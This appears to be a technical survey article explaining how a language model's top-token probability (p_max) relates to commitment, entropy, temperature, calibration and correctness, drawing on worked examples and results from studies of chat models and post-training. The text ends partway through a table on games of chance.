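# The top-token probability of a language model as a measure of how committed it is to a decision

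## What the top-token probability measures, from a uniform to a one-hot distribution

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The largest of these is the top-token probability, or p_max. Many papers call this the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The top-token probability, p_max, matters most at decision points, where the next token settles a choice, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, a yes or no, or the name of an action. Researchers and engineers often use p_max there to measure how certain the model is, or how committed it is to one option. The model already computes p_max as it generates text, so getting it takes almost no extra computation and doesn't require a second run or knowing the right answer.

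"Commitment" has several meanings, and a model can be committed in one sense but not another. Concentration means that the probability lies on one option now. Stability means the leading option will stay the same as the model continues writing. Robustness means it will stay the same if the question is reworded or someone intervenes on the model. By definition, p_max measures concentration. Only experiments can establish whether it also predicts stability or robustness.

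### From scores to probabilities

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, works through a decision small enough to compute by hand. A customer-support agent has the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please" as its context. Its next token comes from a toy vocabulary of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request.

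The model turns the context into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, which in this example is (1.0, 0.5). Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector of the same length and a learned constant. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's vector by the hidden vector entry by entry, sums the products and adds the constant. This raw score is called a logit. The token for looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and the constant zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The tokens for the other three actions have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Logits can be negative, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

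The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The four exponentials are about 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and their sum is 19.125. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. So p_max is 0.637, the probability of looking up the order.

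Because of the division, p_max depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four leaves it unchanged. The gap of 1.15 between the top two logits makes the top action about 3.2 times as probable as the runner-up. Even when the context suits none of the four actions, their probabilities still sum to one, and one of them is still the highest.

### The range, and a correction for the number of options

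In a uniform distribution, every token has the same probability, so p_max is 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens. In a one-hot distribution, a single token has all the probability and p_max is 1. Finite logits always give a p_max below 1, although printed values often round to 1.0. Over a set of K options, the minimum is 1/K, which is 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

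The floor makes raw values hard to compare. A p_max of 0.55 is close to the minimum for a yes-or-no question and far above it for a question with ten options. A simple correction puts the floor at 0 and leaves the ceiling at 1:

(p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This correction changes 0.40 over four options to 0.20, and the support agent's 0.637 to 0.52. It changes 0.55 to 0.10 with two options and to 0.50 with ten. Both the corrected and uncorrected measures are older than language models. Statisticians use one minus the corrected value to measure variation around the most common category. Ecologists call the uncorrected p_max the Berger–Parker index and use it for the share of the most abundant species in a sample.

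### What rescaling to the options hides

Many evaluations use only the probabilities of the permitted answers, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and other tokens share the remaining 0.90. A model that samples from the full distribution would write A at this position 6% of the time, but the rescaled probability of A is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, which makes the model seem fairly inclined towards A.

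*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably language models answer when the prompt varies, uses both the raw probability of the predicted letter and that probability rescaled over the answer letters. Rescaling excludes the probability that the model assigns to whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of a reasoning passage. Neither form measures the answer a model will give after writing out its reasoning.

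Researchers have long known that a language model can put probability on tokens outside the answer options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that listing the choices in the prompt and adding even one worked example moves more probability onto the choices, but this does not always improve accuracy.

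Rescaling probabilities over only the permitted answers can produce a nearly one-hot distribution even when the model gave those answers almost no probability. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its prompt quotes a reading-comprehension question, including the choices A to D and the instruction to answer with a letter. It then asks the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly, and permits only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On one such prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the token "A" a probability of 1.0 after rounding, so it was about to answer the quoted question instead of making a forecast. The first tokens of the five permitted forecasts had a combined probability of 5.36 × 10⁻¹², of which the digit 5 had 5.27 × 10⁻¹². Rescaling over those five tokens would give the forecast of 50 a probability of about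 0.98.

The case was typical of the prompt, since an answer letter was the top token in 118 of 120 variants. As a check, Guo and colleagues propose the option mass, which is the summed probability of the options' distinct first tokens. They treat a median below 0.5 as a collapse of the measurement. In their experiments, beginning the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median option mass from below 0.5 to above it on all nine models they scored.

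If an option is longer than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that these products sum to at most one across the options, with any remaining probability on other text. If two options begin with the same token, p_max at the first position cannot distinguish between them.

### One value, many distributions

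Even when it is computed over the full vocabulary without rescaling, p_max doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. If p_max is 0.5, the other 0.5 may be on a single token or spread equally over 1,000 tokens at 0.0005 each.

The margin, the probability of the top option minus that of the second, is 0 with the single rival and 0.4995 with the thousand. Entropy also separates the two. It measures how widely the whole distribution spreads:

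H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

When the top token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin, and the choice could as easily have gone the other way. If a thousand other tokens split the rest equally, the entropy is about 5.98 bits, roughly that of a uniform choice among 63 tokens. Each of the thousand then has a probability of only one in two thousand, although together they are as probable as the top token.

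The maximum entropy grows with the number of options. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) computes both MSP and entropy for multiple-choice answers, and it reports a normalised entropy so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared.

A related measure, min-entropy, is −log₂ p_max. It is p_max on a logarithmic scale, so it carries no further information and equals 1 bit in both distributions. Sason and Verdú (2017) recall, in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, that 1 − p_max is the smallest possible chance of error for someone who must guess a random outcome from its distribution alone. So if a language model samples its next token, someone who always guesses the top token will be right a fraction p_max of the time. This measures how predictable the model's next token is, not whether its answer is true.

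Sason and Verdú also set out the tightest limits that p_max places on entropy. With M possible tokens, the entropy is at most

(1 − p_max) log₂(M − 1) + h(p_max)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. A distribution reaches this ceiling when all the rivals are equally probable. It reaches the floor when as many tokens as possible match the leader and one more takes what is left over, as in 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If n is the largest whole number not above 1/p_max, the floor is h(n·p_max) + n·p_max·log₂ n. The formulas give these limits, in bits:

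| p_max | Lowest entropy | Highest, 4 options | Highest, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 12.52 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 8.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 2.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

When p_max is close to 1, it nearly determines the entropy. It also guarantees a wide margin over the runner-up, whose probability can be at most 1 − p_max. At a p_max of 0.9, for example, the margin is at least 0.8. In the middle of the range, the same p_max can occur with very different entropies over a full vocabulary.

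The limits can also be used to check published figures. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) plots normalised entropy against the top option's probability for 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, averaged over three small models. It describes the questions from ARC, a school science test, as concentrated near a top-option probability of 1.0, and those from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as more widely spread. But it reports a mean normalised entropy of 0.572 for ARC. On the usual definition, that is 1.14 bits over four options, so the ceiling formula allows a mean p_max of at most about 0.77, and many ARC questions must lie well below 1.0.

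p_max is also popular because it can be computed from limited output. Entropy requires the whole distribution, and companies that sell access to a model may reveal only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) could retrieve the top 200 log probabilities per token from open models, which covered around 99% of the total probability, but only 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty values are enough to compute p_max and the margin exactly, but the entropy calculation would miss the contribution of the remaining tokens.

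### Committal and distributional uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of uncertainty that capture part of this contrast, and uses them to predict whether a stretch of reasoning ends in a right answer. Committal uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the selected token. This is the variance of a variable that equals 1 if the model outputs that token and 0 otherwise. Distributional uncertainty is the entropy. Both are defined as averages over all plausible settings of the model's parameters, but in practice they are computed only at the setting that training produced.

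They describe a token with p near 1 as winning by "concentration". A token that is only marginally less unlikely than its alternatives wins by "elimination". Three of their examples, with the missing values filled in, put the definitions to the test:

| Distribution | p_max | p(1 − p) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on one token, the rest over 49,999 others | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 1.07 |
| Two tokens tied | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
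| 0.15 on one token, the rest over 1,000 others | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 9.08 |

Entropy alone is not enough to distinguish the dominant-token case from the tie. The two entropies are nearly equal, and the dominant-token case has the slightly higher one because the small contributions of the other 49,999 tokens add up. Their committal uncertainties differ by a factor of five.

The expression p(1 − p) fails as a measure of commitment for the diffuse distribution. It peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides, so the diffuse case scores about half as uncertain as the tie, although its top token would be sampled less than a third as often. A token at 0.15 gets the same score as one at 0.85, and a token at 0.001 would score lower than one at 0.95, and so would appear more committed. Grünefeld and colleagues call the committal uncertainty of the diffuse case high, which is fair given that the maximum is 0.25,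 but the expression still wrongly ranks the diffuse case as less uncertain than the tie. This problem does not arise with only two options, because p_max cannot then fall below 0.5. Using 1 − p_max avoids it for any number of options.

### Temperature, and why repetition proves little

All these values depend on the temperature, T, which the model's operator chooses. Every logit is divided by T before softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 after squaring, and 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. The support agent's 0.637 becomes 0.869 at T = 0.5 and 0.453 at T = 2. Changing T keeps the options in the same order but changes p_max, so values taken at different temperatures are not comparable.

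As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding makes behaviour repeatable even when p_max is low. If four actions have probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, a greedy agent takes the first one on every run, while an agent sampling at temperature 1 takes it about one time in four. A hundred identical greedy runs therefore show which action was most probable, but not by how much. Restarting greedy decoding from any point in a greedy text also reproduces the rest of it, whatever p_max is, so the final answer cannot vary. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), a theoretical treatment of when an answer becomes settled, calls this constancy "a tautology of deterministic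 decoding".

Rounding also limits repeatability. Computers round their results in ways that depend on the number format and on how the software groups the calculations. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) repeated an identical greedy setup on 60 prompts and found no differences. Changing only how the machine carried out the calculation, for example by processing four prompts together, altered between 60% and 69% of outputs within 128 tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) switched six models between two 16-bit number formats, and outputs diverged for between 49% and 100% of prompts. More precise arithmetic greatly reduces this divergence. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems diverged across configurations in a 16-bit format, compared with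 2.2% in a 32-bit one.

These percentages are of whole texts, where one flipped token can change everything after it. Du and colleagues found that the risk of a flip at a single decision point depends mainly on the logit gap between the top two tokens, which p_max alone does not determine. If p_max is 0.5 and one rival holds the rest of the probability, the gap is zero and the smallest rounding error can decide the outcome. If a thousand rivals share the rest equally, the gap is about 6.9, far too wide for rounding error to matter.

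### Stability and robustness

A strict definition of stability requires the leading answer to stay the same as the text continues. For yes-or-no questions, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* defines the commitment time as the earliest point at which the model's final answer leads by at least a set amount and then keeps the lead until the model starts to state it. The commitment time can't be identified from p_max at that point alone, because it depends on the text that follows.

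A model can still change its preference after its top-token probability, p_max, has become high. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked the probability of each of four actions while agents reasoned about what to do. When the action that the agent eventually took already had a probability above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch in preference was still 0.089. This figure probably understates how often preferences switch after p_max exceeds 0.9, because it covers only moments when the eventual action was the preferred one. An observer following p_max live would also see moments when a different action had a probability above 0.9, and each of those ordinarily involves a later switch.

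Testing robustness requires a different experiment, one that disturbs the model or the question. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on grade-school mathematics problems. In its example, the most probable first tokens were numbers and symbols, which start a direct answer, until the intervention made "Let", a common opening for step-by-step working, the top token. Earlier interventions had stronger effects than later ones. The paper suggests that by the time of a late intervention, the model may have "effectively committed to" an answer. A simpler explanation it gives is that an early change leaves more room for the intermediate calculations. The effect of timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and testing whether p_max predicts robustness would require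 sorting the cases by p_max before disturbing them.

### Commitment and being right

A model can be committed in every one of these senses and still be wrong. Thoria and colleagues use the term "committed failure" for cases where a model commits early to an incorrect line of reasoning. Such a model can give the same wrong answer on run after run, and a reader could mistake that agreement for evidence that the answer is right. To learn whether a high p_max goes with correct answers, a researcher has to compare the probabilities with answers already marked right or wrong.

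Under the standard definition in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a calibrated model gets, for example, 80% of the answers right to which it assigns a probability of 80%. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee calibration because, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out, neither learning to predict the next token nor later training on human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often it is right.

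AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that gave every answer a probability of 0.8 and got 80% of them right would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gave 0.99 to its right answers and 0.98 to its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly calibrated, unless it was nearly always right.

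A score can still rank better than chance when its options hold almost none of the probability. In a test on MMLU by Guo and colleagues, the words "True" and "False" together held a median of no more than 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the probability, yet the rescaled comparison between them reached an AUROC of 0.66. In another of their tests, reader forecasts taken at the wrong position had an average AUROC of 0.49, which rose to 0.62 once the reply began with suitable words. A tiny option mass is a good reason to distrust a score, but it takes marked answers to show whether the score works.

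An AUROC also depends on which correct and incorrect responses are compared. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) construct a case with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are correct and all ten have a certainty score of one. On the hard question, one response is correct and all ten have a score of zero. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help choose among responses to the same question.

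## Top-answer probability and correctness on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare p_max with correctness, because the model can answer with a single token, which can be checked against an answer key. The comparison matters to anyone who wants a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, trace the idea of declining to answer to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition, in which a case is rejected if its largest class probability falls below a threshold.

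The penalty for a wrong answer determines the threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 if c is 1, and 0.67 if c is 2. Choosing it this way requires no marked examples, but the probabilities must be calibrated. If they are, a model that answers only when p_max is above 0.95 will be wrong on at most 5% of the questions it answers.

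### Evidence from earlier classifiers

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether p_max could be used to detect a classifier's mistakes. They measured how well p_max alone separated the test examples a network classified correctly from those it got wrong, using networks for images, text and speech. The AUROC was 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.82 on film reviews that the network had to label positive or negative.

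The p_max values themselves were misleadingly high. The average was 0.80 on the CIFAR-10 photographs that the network got wrong, and 0.91 when a network for handwritten digits was given random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in probability. With ten classes, a top logit 4.5 above nine equal ones gives a p_max of 0.91. p_max still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually had an even higher p_max.

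Researchers usually summarise the mismatch between probability and accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by top-answer probability (p_max) and find the gap in each bin between the average p_max and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A bin with an average p_max of 0.95 where 60% of the answers are right has a gap of 0.35.

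*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) used this measure. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2025) cites it for the finding that larger networks tended to be more overconfident. Guo et al. also popularised temperature scaling, a correction that sets the temperature T to the value that best fits a set of labelled examples. An overconfident network needs a T above 1.

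Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, because it keeps the options in the same order. It can change the AUROC only when there are more than two options, because its effect on p_max then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. For example, doubling the temperature lowers a p_max of 0.72 to 0.48 when three other options share the rest equally, but it lowers a p_max of 0.51 only to 0.505 when a single option has the rest, so the two questions swap places in the ranking.

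### Pretrained models and chat models

A pretrained or "base" language model has learned only to predict the next token. Companies then post-train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using example answers, human preferences or reinforcement learning. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that the pretrained models in one series were well calibrated. They also briefly examined one fine-tuned model, which Plaut and colleagues note was quite miscalibrated.

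OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described a similar contrast within one model. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), the report recorded a larger calibration error after post-training but did not analyse how the probabilities had shifted. Both results are for models that are now several generations old, and each comes from a single model family.

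Later work found that base models were also remarkably well calibrated when they answered open-ended questions rather than choosing a letter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled answers to such questions and measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording.

### Fifteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues ran the broadest early test of p_max in chat models. They tested 13 open models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and WinoGrande (working out who or what a sentence refers to). Each model answered 21,407 questions in two phrasings, for a total of 642,210 prompts across the 15 models.

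The prompt asked for the letter of the answer followed by a full stop, with no explanation, and the models replied using greedy decoding. Plaut and colleagues searched each reply for the first letter in that format and recorded its probability over the full vocabulary, which is p_max under greedy decoding. In 87% of replies, the letter and full stop came first. The search failed in 0.4% of replies, and they counted those answers as wrong and set p_max to zero. This makes the measure look slightly better than it is, because those errors automatically rank below everything else. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, instead of using the letter's probability alone, gave similar results.

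Most of the models were overconfident. Many had a p_max above 0.95 on groups of questions where they were right only 60% of the time, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. Across the 15 models, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was −0.07. With so few models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.46, so this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. But the Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration errors than the Llama 3.0 models, with very similar accuracy, so something other than accuracy must affect calibration.

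Accuracy was much more strongly related to ranking than to calibration. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.81, with an interval from about 0.51 to 0.93. An October 2024 version by Plaut and colleagues, with 14 models, found nearly the same correlations with accuracy, −0.21 for calibration error and 0.83 for AUROC. Its most accurate model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an AUROC of 0.855.

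Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose p_max is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. Its p_max ranks the answers perfectly, but if the model gets 70% of questions right, its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. With a penalty of two points per error, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.67, so the model would answer every question and average 0.1 points per question. A threshold of 0.85, which could be found from a few marked answers, would remove every error and raise the average to 0.7.

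Plaut and colleagues tested this approach on the real models in their study. They chose the threshold that scored best on 20 random questions and applied it to the remaining questions. The last two columns below give points per hundred questions, with a penalty of two points per error.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 | −111.8 | −5.7 |
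| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.693 | −25.7 | 2.8 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but abstaining raised SOLAR's score by 3.4 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 25.4. The gains differed because the models' AUROCs differed, so accuracy only loosely predicts an individual model's AUROC. Falcon's large gain means little, since a model that never answered would score zero.

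GPT-4o had the highest AUROC, but abstaining raised its score by only 1.5 points, whereas abstaining on exactly its wrong answers would have raised it by 26.7. The small sample used to set the threshold may be part of the reason, since a model that is right 87% of the time makes only two or three mistakes in 20 questions. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, abstention made almost no difference to GPT-4o (73.2 to 73.5), because abstaining then raises the expected score only on answers that are more likely wrong than right, and a strong model gives few of those.

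The results also varied by benchmark. In the 14-model version, the average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande and between 0.67 and 0.72 on the other four. Accuracy on WinoGrande was not unusually low, and Plaut and colleagues suspect that its deliberately tricky sentences explain the low AUROC. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.78 on WinoGrande.

The two phrasings of the prompt gave similar AUROCs, so the overall relationship between p_max and correctness held when the wording changed. Robustness requires individual answers to stay the same, which the experiment doesn't show because Plaut and colleagues compared averages. The experiment also doesn't test stability, since the models gave their letter immediately, with no reasoning during which they could change it.

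Medical exam questions gave a similar ranking result. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability of the answer token with the confidence that chatbots expressed when asked. AUROCs ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to 0.87 for GPT-4o with token probability, and from 0.52 to 0.68 with expressed confidence. The models were again generally overconfident.

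### Why rewarding right answers can concentrate probability

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that post-trained models are overconfident because of what their training optimises. For example, suppose a model is given many questions that it can't tell apart, and the right answer is A in 70% of them and B in the other 30%. Let p be the probability the model gives to A.

In supervised training, the model sees the right letter and incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that letter. Its average loss is

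−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.99 it rises to 1.39, because the right letter has a probability of only 0.01 in 30% of cases. The loss is lowest when p matches how often A is right, which here is 0.7.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model samples a letter and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

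The average reward increases linearly with p up to p = 1. A model that keeps p at 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always answers A gets 0.70. The reward depends only on which letter the model picked, so a wrong answer receives the same reward whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

Training moves p towards 1 in small steps. Each update makes sampled answers more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below. A is right more often than B, so its probability rises on average. In this example, the average change in the logit gap between A and B is proportional to 0.4p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1 and approaches zero only when one letter has nearly all the probability. Two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, limit how far a single update can move the probabilities, which slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

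Some training runs also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps the best p below 1. If the penalty has weight β, the best odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.4/β). If p starts at 0.7, the best p is 0.78 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss depends on how much the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown since training began. If A is preferred to B in every pair, the loss keeps falling as the odds of A grow and never reaches a minimum. Even if A is preferred in only 70% of pairs, with the scaling parameter β set to 0.1, the loss is lowest when the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of about 4,800.

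Supervised training does not guarantee calibration, however. Each training question has only one right answer, so a model that can memorise the questions reduces its loss by giving every right answer a probability near 1. It may then be just as certain of wrong answers to new questions. The image classifiers that Chuan Guo's team found overconfident were trained with the same kind of loss. The training data must also resemble the task, because a model that has learned how often people write an answer may not have learned how often that answer is true.

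### Retraining one model in three ways

Xie and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained three copies for 1,600 steps on the same data, one with supervised training, one with GRPO and one with DPO. The data covered seven benchmarks, which they also used for evaluation. For the four classification tasks, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the permitted labels. For the other three tasks, which had open answers, the model answered and then judged its own answer with a yes or no. The score was the rescaled probability of "Yes".

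| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training clearly improved both measures. Xie and colleagues also conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages only partly support this. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged and DPO lowered it by 0.021, while calibration error fell under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model even if its probabilities don't change. This explanation fits the results for GRPO, which raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 2.8, but doesn't fully fit those for DPO, which raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered calibration error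 by 4.6.

Two of the seven tasks, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, use lettered options. DPO left the AUROC at 0.803 on CommonsenseQA and raised it from 0.809 to 0.850 on HellaSwag. GRPO lowered it to 0.786 on CommonsenseQA and barely changed it on HellaSwag. Supervised training raised it to 0.847 on CommonsenseQA and 0.898 on HellaSwag.

The starting model had already been through GRPO at the end of its original training, so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. It provides less evidence about how much reinforcement learning damages a well-calibrated model. The supervised training also used the same benchmarks as the test, so the repair may not carry over to other kinds of question.

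Supervised training changed the spread of the scores as well as their average. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, only about 6% of the original model's yes-or-no scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest were near 0 or 1, so the scores rarely indicated moderate doubt. After supervised training, about 82% lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

Rescaling also affected the results. When Xie and colleagues used raw probabilities instead, the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B, another small model, fell from 0.748 to 0.538, while that of GLM-4-9B barely changed (0.792 versus 0.791). The raw and rescaled forms of p_max can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model's probabilities help predict its mistakes.

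### Larger models and exceptions

Experiments on more models confirm that post-training usually, but not always, harms calibration. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration. The models tended to be less certain on questions where people were slower or more divided in their answers, but the correlation was only weak to moderate, and instruction tuning weakened it.

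Müller and colleagues tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers, with up to 70 billion parameters. They had the models answer with a single letter and rescaled the probabilities over the options. In most families, instruction tuning raised the calibration error, and many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration errors were larger on questions that need several steps, such as school mathematics and graduate-level science, than on the mostly factual questions of MMLU.

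GLM-4-9B is an exception in the results of Xie and colleagues. As released, it had calibration errors of 0.025 on CommonsenseQA and 0.016 on HellaSwag, with AUROCs above 0.82 on both. Its yes-or-no judgements of its own open-ended answers were much worse calibrated, with an error of 0.315 on TriviaQA. A post-trained model can therefore have well-calibrated probabilities for answer letters but be poorly calibrated on other tasks.

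Müller and colleagues found that results for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the letter, differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one final letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it spread across several letters, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that differences in training explain the split, but they had no access to the training details.

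A letter's probability after a chain of thought also has a limited meaning, because it depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose a model reasons about the same question ten times, ends on A seven times and on B three times, and gives the final letter a probability of 0.99 each time. The model looks certain in each run, but its overall chance of answering A is about 0.7. For long answers, Müller and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled responses was well calibrated, while the three methods they tried that did not rely on agreement were not.

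Tao and colleagues report the main result in the opposite direction. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 had better calibration and AUROC than the base versions. But their token-probability score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, including a short explanation, rather than p_max at the answer letter. In a 100-token response where the letter has a probability of 0.5 and every other token has 0.99, the score is 0.98. Post-training could improve this score by changing how a model words its explanations, even if the probability of the letter became less reliable.

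## Coin flips and synonyms, where spread and doubt come apart

A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and each answer has one label. If either condition fails, p_max can stop tracking the model's doubt. A coin flip has no right answer in advance, but a model can put all its probability on one side even though it gives the correct odds when asked. The answer to an open question may have many wordings, and a model can spread its probability over several opening words that all lead to that answer.

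### Ten games of chance

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts with known odds. Some asked for an action, such as flipping a coin, rolling a six-sided die or spinning an American roulette wheel, and others for a choice from a set, such as a playing card or a Shakespeare play. A second version of each prompt added words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every prompt asked for only the result, so the models answered immediately. They sampled five responses to each version from each model and averaged the probability the model assigned to its answer.

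Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten die rolls.

| Prompt | Model | Probability of the answer, plain prompt | With "fair" or similar | True odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Coin | DeepSeek-Chat | 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Die | GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.167 |
| Die | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.3 | 0.593 | 0.167 |
| Playing card | GPT-4.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.019 |
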